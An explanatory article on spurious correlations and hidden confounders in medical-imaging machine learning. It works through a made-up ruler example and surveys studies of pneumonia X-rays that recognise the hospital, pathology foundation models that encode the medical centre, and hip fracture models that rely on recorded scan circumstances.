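# Spurious correlations and hidden confounders in safety-critical training data

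## What a spurious correlation is and why an ordinary test misses it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the collected data but does not come from the thing the system should learn. It may vanish or reverse once the system is in use. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a program trained on them can identify cows well by detecting grass, but then miss a cow on a beach. The same problem is more serious in neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted on example data) that read medical scans or steer cars, where a mistake can injure someone. Developers often find out late because such a model scores well on the standard test.

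### Training, testing and the usual scores

Most of these systems are built by supervised training. Developers collect examples, each with an input (such as a photograph of a mole) and a label (benign or malignant, from a biopsy). The model computes an output for each input, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label. An optimiser then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. After enough rounds, the model's outputs closely match the labels on its training examples.

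A model that had only memorised its training examples would still do well on them. So developers set aside some examples before training, usually at random, and test the model on those. This is an internal test, because the test examples are new to the model but come from the same sources as the training data. An external test uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training, such as another hospital.

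For a model that classifies moles as malignant or benign, sensitivity is the share of malignant moles it flags, and specificity is the share of benign moles it does not flag. Both depend on where the developer sets the alarm threshold, and lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not show which part of the picture produced the ranking.

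### Sorting out the vocabulary

The terms are a mess. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities chase the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.)

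Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the two are correlated by chance or because a third variable drives both. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word more loosely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12. In 126 papers, a correlation was spurious because it fails on new data, and in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. Others called a correlation spurious because a human would not use it or because it does harm. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends largely on what the developer intends. That seems right about which features ought to count, but whether an association still holds at the next hospital is a matter of fact.

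*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., December 2024) is a taxonomy that gives the tidiest formal treatment. It starts from a task and a list of the features relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between the label and a feature not on that list is spurious. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The paper's running example is a classifier that should separate waterbirds from landbirds by the look of the bird, in photographs where waterbirds mostly appear over water. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water would become relevant and a correlation between the label and the bird's beak would be spurious.

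*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. This matters in practice because a perfect correlation leaves no counterexamples to teach a model not to rely on the attribute.

Steinmann and colleagues also separate spurious correlations by origin. Some are world-induced, as when waterbirds appear against water because they spend more time there. Others are sampling-induced, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Such a signature is an artefact, meaning a trace that data collection leaves in the input. Artefacts can be visible, like a ruler or a skin marker, or invisible, like a scanner's noise pattern.

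The term "confounder" causes the most confusion. Strictly, it means a common cause of two variables. Suppose a specialist clinic sees more cancers than a family practice and also photographs moles next to a ruler. The clinic is then the confounder, because it affects both whether a ruler appears and how likely the mole is to be malignant. Many machine-learning papers use the word loosely and would call the ruler itself the confounder. If the dataset doesn't record the clinic, nobody can check or balance it directly. Steinmann and colleagues point out that shortcuts can also arise without a confounder. A model can predict a cause from its effect, and this stops working when something else starts to control the effect.

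A spurious correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it, and finding the cue in the model's internal features proves little more. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) illustrates this with a model for tissue slides, whose features could be used to identify the source hospital with an AUC of 0.948. Filtering the features to suppress that information lowered the AUC for hospital to 0.579 but the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis hardly needed the hospital information that the model had encoded.

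### A ruler worth a factor of three

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of pictures of malignant and benign moles, and a ruler appears in 60% of the malignant pictures and 20% of the benign ones. These figures are made up, but rulers do appear in real skin photographs.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing a ruler multiplies the odds of malignancy by 60/20, or 3, and seeing no ruler multiplies them by 40/80, or one half. This assumes that, among moles with the same diagnosis, the ruler's presence is unrelated to the mole's appearance. If a mole's appearance alone supports odds of 1 to 2, a 33% chance of cancer, a ruler beside it raises the odds to 3 to 2, a 60% chance. That inference is sound within this dataset, where 60% of such pictures show cancer.

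Now suppose a clinic uses the model, and a ruler appears in 40% of its pictures of either kind. The correct factor is 40/40, or 1, so the ruler carries no information. But the model's parameters are fixed, so it still multiplies the odds by 3 when there is a ruler and halves them when there isn't. The halving is arguably worse, because a mole that should get a probability of 60% gets 43%, and a model that flags moles only at even odds or higher won't flag it.

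Suppose also that judging moles "suspicious" or "not suspicious" by appearance correctly classifies 70% of malignant moles and 70% of benign ones in any setting. With the alarm threshold set at a 50% probability of malignancy, three possible rules score as follows.

| Rule | Internal test: sensitivity / specificity | Internal AUC | In use: sensitivity / specificity | AUC in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
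| Appearance only | 70% / 70% | 0.70 | 70% / 70% | 0.70 |
| Ruler only | 60% / 80% | 0.70 | 40% / 60% | 0.50 |
| Both, combined by Bayes' rule | 88% / 56% | 0.79 | 82% / 42% | 0.60 |

The internal test is misleading because the data are split at random, which gives the held-out set the same 60/20 pattern as the training set, apart from sampling noise. A developer who picks the rule with the highest internal AUC will pick the combined rule, which scores 0.79 internally but 0.60 in the clinic, where the plain appearance rule would have scored 0.70. A larger held-out set does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the internal AUC more precise.

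Delzer and Bender describe the same problem one step earlier, in the validation split, the held-out data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. This split usually contains the same correlation. Where the correlation is very strong, the split has too few counter-examples (malignant without a ruler, benign with a ruler) to guide the choice reliably.

A model that relies on a spurious correlation fails differently from an overfitted one. An overfitted model has learned quirks of individual training examples, so it does badly on held-out examples and the internal test catches it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with nested sets. Of all the rules that fit the training data, only some also pass an internal test, and only some of those hold up on systematically different data. Shortcuts are the rules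 that pass the internal test but fail on the different data.

In their toy example, a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned position. It could also have passed the first test by recognizing shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended feature.

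### Why training favours the easy feature

The loss compares outputs with labels, so it treats a feature that is causally linked to the label the same as one that coincides with it because of how the data was collected. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a theorem formalizing this for a simple class of models. Their inputs have a core part that determines the label (a boat) and a spurious part that tends to accompany it (a blue background). To measure reliance on the background, they swap the boat for an unrelated object and check whether the output still follows the old label.

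With plain linear regression and more examples than input dimensions, that reliance averages zero. But practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights, because a moderate one lowers the error on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli proved, for Gaussian data with enough examples and some further conditions, that the penalty with the lowest internal test error falls in a range where reliance on the background is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning for the best internal score therefore leaves the model partly reliant on the background. They also showed that a simplified neural network with far more parameters than examples behaves as if it had such a penalty even when nobody adds one. Linear regression is much simpler than a modern image model, so the proof shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't estimate how large the effect is in practice.

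Ease of learning also makes a model more likely to rely on a spurious correlation. Standard training tends to arrive at simple rules, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

Training does not reliably settle on the cues that predict best, even by the standard of the internal test. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked a handwritten digit on top of a vehicle photograph, always a zero with a car and a one with a truck, and trained four standard image networks on the combined pictures. All four reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles between pictures then made no difference, while shuffling the digits left the outputs unrelated to the label. The networks could have learned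 from the vehicles, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4%. In another experiment, on artificial data, networks were given one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and several complicated cues that were always right. They used only the simple cue, and their accuracy stuck at about 95%.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that explain this: predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, how easily a model can extract it. In one experiment, each picture held a circle and a square whose colours were imperfect indicators of the class. An 18-layer image network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable indicator. Linear models showed little of this bias, a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding depth increased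 it. A ruler's straight, high-contrast marks look alike in every photograph, so it should be highly available.

Some of the early claims need qualifying. Shah and colleagues built their datasets to provoke the effect. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to learn simpler features first and rely on them more, but they still use complex ones, according to work reviewed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). Later work also disputes the standard example, Geirhos and colleagues' claim that image networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that such networks rely mostly on local shape. Medical imaging models relied more on colour,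 so the easy cue can differ between fields.

Would more data fix it? Sometimes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. Each candidate rule costs a fixed number of bits to write down, plus some wasted bits for every label that it predicts imperfectly:

total cost = bits for the rule + (number of examples × wasted bits per label)

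More training data can stop a model from relying on a simple spurious cue, such as a ruler in an image, but it can also lead the model to rely on a more intricate one, such as a scanner's signature. Suppose training favours the rule with the lowest total number of bits, counting those needed to describe the rule and the extra bits needed to encode each label. A simple rule based on the ruler takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per label, while the intended rule, based on the object itself, takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 per label. The ruler rule has the lower total up to 4,500 examples, and the intended rule has the lower total beyond that. A third rule, which recognises each data source by an intricate signature and exploits what is typical there, takes 11,000 bits and 0.05 per label. It has the lowest total beyond 200,000 examples, and it may fail on any source it has not seen. Marty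 and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, with a misleading colour as the easy cue and a bank of tiny watermarks as the intricate one, and found that networks moved between rules along the path the theory predicts.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the ruler table, a rule that looks at the mole and a rule that looks only at the ruler both have an internal AUC of 0.70, so a developer can't use internal AUC to choose between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good internal scores. If those models rely on different features, then which one the developer gets depends on something arbitrary.

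D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, where the shortcut gives the best internal score, as in the combined row of the table. Their example is surgical ink around moles that a doctor already suspected were cancerous.

To look for underspecification, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The copies were nearly interchangeable on the internal ImageNet test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the internal test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

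They repeated the exercise with ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, which again differed only in their random starting values in the last stage of training. The models' AUCs varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models gave equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, but chance is unlikely to explain the greater variation in AUC (p = 0.007).

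Retraining with a few different seeds and comparing the copies on unfamiliar data is therefore an easy check, and disagreement between them is a warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because if relying on the ruler improves the internal score, every seed is likely to learn it and all the copies will make the same mistake.

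## Pneumonia screening that recognised the hospital

Pneumonia appears on a chest X-ray as a patchy white area in the lungs, and several other conditions look similar. In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues presented CheXNet, a neural network that they said could detect pneumonia at the level of a radiologist. Their training and test X-rays came from the same hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the network to test how well it would work at other hospitals.

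They gathered 158,323 frontal films from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient network. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. By those labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The team trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both, and kept Indiana for an external test. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient had films in both the training and the test data. These were the AUCs:

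| Training films | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

### Why the pooled score beats both halves

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The networks trained on a single hospital scored about the same on their own hospital's films (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the training data therefore barely helped the network tell sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital. The higher pooled score comes from comparing films across hospitals.

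In the pooled test, most of the positive–negative pairs behind the AUC set a Mount Sinai positive against an NIH negative, and a network can rank all of those correctly just by recognising Mount Sinai. How far would that get a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film? Call *p* the share of positive films that come from Mount Sinai, and *q* the share of negative films that do. The rule wins when the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). It ties when both films come from the same hospital, and ties count half:

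AUC = *p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = (1 + *p* − *q*)/2

Mount Sinai had 14,515 positive films and NIH had 1,353, so *p* = 14,515/15,868 = 0.915. Mount Sinai had 27,881 negative films and NIH had 110,767, so *q* = 27,881/138,648 = 0.201. The AUC is therefore (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues added this baseline only after outside review of their analysis. They got 0.861 on the test films, where Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was slightly higher than in the full dataset.

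A similar calculation reproduces the 0.931. About 73.7% of the pairs in the test set match a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative, 18.2% lie within Mount Sinai and 6.5% within NIH. A model that ranked films by hospital first, and by their appearance only within each hospital, would correctly rank all of the first group, 80.5% of the Mount Sinai pairs and 73.3% of the NIH pairs. The total is 0.737 + 0.147 + 0.048, or 0.931 after rounding. This match doesn't prove that the network worked this way, because a model that used real signs of pneumonia would also rank many of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. But the pooled score is no evidence of any skill beyond that shown by the two within-hospital figures and an ability to recognise the hospital.

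The pooled network scored 0.815 at Indiana, ahead of 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained at a single hospital. But its internal test score of 0.931 was a poor guide to how it would perform there. With the alarm threshold set on each test set to catch 95% of pneumonia, it correctly cleared 71% of the films without pneumonia in the internal test but only 23% at Indiana, which would make it close to useless for screening.

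### Changing only where the cases came from

Hospitals differ in many ways, so the natural comparison can't show that unequal prevalence was the cause. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Pneumonia made up 5% of every dataset, with equal rates in men and women, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a separate network on each dataset. The hospital-only column below applies the formula above to each dataset.

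| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, recognising the hospital did not help the network predict it, and the internal and external AUCs matched. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell, and the network with the highest internal AUC had the lowest at Indiana.

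The rise in internal AUC is better supported than the fall at Indiana. The rise is large and statistically clear, but the fall rests on just 39 films with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the balanced and the most lopsided networks overlap. The paper's significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own external score, so they establish that a gap opened up between the two, and much of that gap comes from the rise in internal AUC. It is harder to say how much real diagnostic ability the networks lost.

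A later experiment had more positive films. Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel, in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, mixed films of children from Guangzhou with films of adults from NIH, and varied how strongly age group was correlated with pneumonia. They tested every network on a matched set, with about 158 films for each combination of age group and diagnosis. (They call this an external test, but the films came from the same two sources as the training data.) When the training data were balanced, the AUC among adults was 0.77. It fell to between 0.73 and 0.75 when one age group supplied 85% of the pneumonia films and the other supplied 85% of the healthy ones, to about 0.69 at 95%, and to about 0.55 at 100%. At 100%, the networks caught fewer than 1% of the pneumonia cases in the age group that had supplied only healthy films. Among children,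 the AUC stayed at 0.98 or above at every level below 100%, so the harm from confounding also depends on how easy pneumonia is to detect. Three different network designs gave almost identical results.

Total splits also occur outside laboratory experiments. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues point to a review of published COVID-19 detectors in which the most common approach was to take the healthy films from the Guangzhou children and the COVID films from adults.

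### Metal markers, film edges and inverted images

To use the shortcut, a network must be able to recognise the hospital from the film. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of NIH test films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of Indiana films.

One strong clue was the small metal token that radiology technicians place on or beside the patient to mark left or right, which looks different from hospital to hospital. Developers could crop out or paint over the token, but a network could still identify the hospital from the rest of the film. The team divided each film into a 7 × 7 grid and tested how well each region identified the source on its own. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such regions.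 The count probably overstates how widely the clues are spread, because these networks combine neighbouring pixels and so each region draws on some of the picture around it. Even so, developers cannot crop out a clue that is in the general texture of a film, perhaps from image processing or file compression. X-rays of bones also carry traces of the scanners that took them.

Training and testing at one hospital doesn't get rid of the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable films taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department was useful for predicting it. The network could separate the films because the two departments used different equipment, Konica Minolta on the wards and Fujifilm in the emergency department. The archive held the Fujifilm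 films inverted, with air showing white, and with distinctive text. An inverted X-ray is easy to spot, but the researchers noticed the inversion only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

Some shortcuts would still work at another hospital. Nearly everywhere, staff take a portable X-ray at the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by a member of the team, shows heatmaps in which the word PORTABLE printed on a film, or the edge of the frame, counts towards a diagnosis. In one film, which the network ranked in the top 3% for pneumonia risk, the strongest support came from the bottom edges of the picture, while two of the most suspicious areas of the lung counted against pneumonia. These films were hand-picked and heatmaps are inexact, but the worry is reasonable. An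 external test wouldn't settle it, because portable films come from sicker patients at the new hospital too. A doctor who orders a portable film already knows that the patient is ill, just as a doctor who sees a chest drain already knows about the collapsed lung. The public NIH dataset doesn't record which films were portable, so nobody can measure how much a network trained on it gains from this shortcut.

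### Different patients and different labelling rules

Part of the prevalence gap comes from differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The rest may come from differences in labelling. The researchers trained a text classifier on a few hundred hand-labelled examples to label Mount Sinai's reports, and they counted a film as positive if the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. NIH used another automatic system, Indiana used human curators, and both assigned the label less readily.

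This does not affect the hospital-only ranking, which scores well whether Mount Sinai has more pneumonia or more generous labels. It does complicate the Indiana scores, because a network with no shortcut could also do worse on milder cases labelled under a stricter rule. The best evidence against that explanation comes from the network trained on the balanced dataset. It was tested on the same Indiana patients, with the same change of labelling rule, and its score barely moved (0.739 to 0.732), although the wide interval is also consistent with a moderate drop.

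### Laboratory traces in tissue slides

The networks in the pneumonia study had about seven million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and were trained on X-rays from two hospitals. Larger models trained on far more varied data might not depend on the hospital. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in pathology, where a laboratory slices tissue thinly, stains it (usually pink and purple) and scans it under a microscope, and each step leaves a trace of the laboratory in the image.

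Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, measured hospital-specific traces in slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public multi-hospital collection that much pathology research depends on. A network identified the hospital that submitted a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. A network given the patients' clinical details instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so differences between patients probably don't explain much of the first network's accuracy. Recolouring the slides to a common standard, the usual remedy, still left the AUC above 0.85 for every cancer.

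The team then checked how much published accuracy might depend on this. Researchers often test by cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, three parts, train on two, test on the third, and rotate. A random split spreads each hospital's slides over all three parts, so the network can learn every hospital's look before the test. Howard and colleagues instead kept all of a hospital's slides in one part. That alone could leave one part with most of the positive cases, so they used an optimisation method to assign hospitals to parts in a way that balanced the outcome as evenly as possible. The method achieved a perfect balance for 32 of 58 outcomes and left serious imbalances for seven.

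Separating the hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics they had predicted under the ordinary split. The AUC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about the same as guessing. Hospitals serve different populations, so a network that recognises the hospital can predict ancestry fairly well. Characteristics that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable, as did several genetic mutations.

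The average drop of 0.069 combines two effects. Separating the hospitals removes the shortcut, but it also tests the network on unfamiliar slides, which is harder even for a model that doesn't use the shortcut. Some of the mutations were also rare enough that chance could have shifted their scores. Even so, a drop to 0.5 is hard to explain without the shortcut.

### Foundation models

Most pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides. The model converts each patch of tissue into a list of numbers called features, and developers train a small classifier on those features for their task. Researchers had some hope that the features would reflect the tissue and not the laboratory, because the pretraining slides are so varied.

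Pathology foundation models capture both the cancer type and the medical centre. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple linear classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. For each patch, they also found the 50 patches with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours, and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its centre. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. The centre also contributed to errors. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2's nearest neighbours got the cancer type wrong, the closest of the misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time,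 compared with the 20% expected by chance.

In June 2026 Kömen and colleagues published PathoROB, a benchmark that extends this to 20 models and 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutions behind the work, the models' features identified the centre with 88–98% accuracy, and one classifier labelled a plainly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it had learned to associate that hospital with healthy tissue. Models with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69 according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), but none of the 20 was fully robust.

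Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) argue in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that every patch should be scored separately, because an average can hide large differences between patches. For each patch, they measure the distance *a* to the nearest patches with the same tissue type from another centre, and the distance *b* to the nearest patches with a different tissue type from the same centre. The margin is (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *a*), which is negative when the centre counts for more than the tissue. On slides of lymph nodes, 13 of 20 models had a positive margin for the typical patch, but every model had some patches with a negative margin, from 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst.

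Most of this evidence concerns what the features contain. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested how classifiers use those features, in an experiment much like the earlier one with engineered prevalence. They trained classifiers on the features of six foundation models, raised the correlation between diagnosis and centre from zero to perfect in five steps, and always tested on slides with no such correlation. Accuracy fell as the correlation rose, across models and datasets. Two models that had trained on images together with text, CONCH and KEEP, were robust when the task was to classify breast cancer subtypes. But robustness on one task is a poor guide to robustness on another. Averaged over the five steps, KEEP's accuracy was 86% on breast cancer subtypes but only 55% at finding cancer in lymph nodes, where guessing gives 50%. Each dataset had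 just two centres, and few real datasets would have a perfect correlation between diagnosis and centre.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, ruled out differences between patients as the explanation for differences between centres by comparing scans of the same patient's tumour. For each of 2,875 people with bowel cancer, they had one slide that a British laboratory had prepared and scanned, and another from the same tumour that a Norwegian laboratory had stained and run through five scanners. They used classifiers built on eight foundation models to predict each patient's outcome from each scan. For six of the models, two scans of the same patient got the same prediction 90–93% of the time. For the other two, it was about 86% and 80%.

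Other results are more encouraging. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that foundation models were consistently more robust than older image networks, though the largest were no better than mid-sized ones. In sarcomas, a rare group of cancers, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* describes three models that performed well with new stains and scanners, particularly after training on a few slides with varied staining.

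Attempts to fix this have had mixed results. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a standard statistical method that estimates each centre's effect on the features and subtracts it. It made matters worse in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset. Henriksen and colleagues did much better by adding loss terms that penalise a classifier for giving different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. Agreement between scans rose above 95% for six of the eight models. In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC with Virchow2's features also rose, from 0.64 to 0.73, which suggests that the scanner information had been interfering with prediction. The method needs the same slides scanned on several machines, so it protects only against differences that somebody thought to collect. ComBat and the margin that Grisi and colleagues propose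 are similarly limited, because both need labels for the centre or other factor.

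## Hip fracture and diet predicted from traces of the clinic

Hospitals record more about an X-ray than the diagnosis, such as which scanner took it and whether the order was urgent. Developers can use those records to check whether a model depends on the circumstances of the scan. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested a model with a sensible target, hip fracture, on patients whose recorded circumstances no longer predicted the diagnosis. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) instead trained models to predict whether a patient avoids beer or refried beans, which no X-ray should reveal, and looked for scores better than chance.

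### What a hip X-ray gives away

Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of them with a fracture. They used 17,587 X-rays for training and 5,970 for testing, with no patient in both groups. They trained separate models to predict 20 variables from the image alone: fracture, five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 "hospital process" variables, including the scanner, the technician, the date and the priority of the order.

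All 20 models beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the order was a priority. For fracture it was 0.78. (*SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, apparently misreads the 1.00 as perfect prediction of fractures.)

Fifteen of the 19 other variables had a statistically significant association with fracture. A model that used only process variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the X-ray model. Adding the image to those variables did not improve the prediction.

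### Matching, step by step

To find out how much of the 0.78 depended on these variables, the team changed the test patients and left the model alone:

1. Keep all 207 fracture films in the test set.
2. Compare the records for each fracture film with the records for every film without a fracture, and compute a distance between them.
3. Pick the closest film without a fracture, and remove it from the pool so that it can't serve twice.
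4. Check that the recorded variables are now distributed alike in the two groups, then run the unchanged model on them.

Gower's distance is the average difference between two patients across the variables. For a number such as age, the difference is divided by the range in the data. For a category such as the scanner, it is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't. In a made-up example, the variables are age, sex, whether the patient fell, and scanner, and ages span 80 years. The fracture patient is a woman of 82 who fell and was X-rayed on scanner A. A woman of 78 who also fell and was X-rayed on scanner A is at a distance of (4/80 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.01. A woman of 82 who did not fall and was X-rayed on scanner B is at (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5, so the first woman is the better match. The calculation doesn't use the pixels, so the same procedure works for voice recordings or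 any other input.

If the matching is good, knowing the scanner or the patient's age no longer changes the odds of a fracture, and a model that relies only on such things should score about 0.5. These were the results:

| Choice of films without a fracture | Total films (patients) | Fracture AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5,970 (2,256) | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 416 (275) | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 (252) | 0.76 |
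| Matched on all five patient traits | 416 (217) | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and process variables | 411 (186) | 0.52 (95% interval 0.46–0.58) |

A developer who matched only on age and sex would have seen almost no change and approved the model. Adding pain, falls and body mass index also evened out the odds of fracture between the two main scanners, which fits the paper's suggestion that staff send different patients to different machines.

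Incomplete records limited the matching. The department was missing for about a third of the films, and the team treated a missing entry as its own category, so two films could count as similar because both lacked the same entry.

### Whether the fall to chance proves reliance on the records

Each test set had 207 fracture films, and a random selection of about the same size still gave 0.77, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the fall. The smaller sample does make the final figure less certain. The 411 films came from only 186 patients, and films of the same patient resemble each other, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider than 0.46–0.58.

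A more serious worry is that matching makes the test harder. The patients without fractures are now older and frailer, and worn hips are harder to read, so even a model with a modest but real ability to see fractures would score lower. But old age alone can't explain the drop, because matching on age and sex had already raised the average age from 67 in the random selection to 75, and that lowered the score by only 0.01.

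Some process variables may also be consequences of the fracture. A patient who can't stand is likely to get an urgent order, so matching on urgency compares patients who have fractures with patients who don't but whose doctors were just as worried. This test is harder than the ordinary one but arguably more useful, since these are the patients for whom a doctor needs help.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) reports that, when predicting sex from brain scans, discarding cases to balance brain size made the models look more accurate than they were, because the discarded cases tended to be harder to classify.

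A second hip fracture detector, which Gale and colleagues built in Australia, is the best evidence that matching doesn't degrade every model's performance. Badgeley and colleagues tested it the same way, and its AUC was 0.99 on both the random selection and the fully matched set. This was a milder test because the Australian data had fewer recorded variables to match on.

The Australian detector was also much more likely to detect a fracture. It had about twice as many training films, and it zoomed in on the hip joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues shrank whole films to 299 × 299 pixels and passed them through a network trained on everyday photographs. They then compressed its 2,048 features to 10 numbers, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. This processing may have erased thin fracture lines. They chose the simple design because they had many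 models to train and compare. The 0.52 is therefore good evidence that this model predicted fractures mainly through the recorded variables, but weak evidence about fracture detectors in general.

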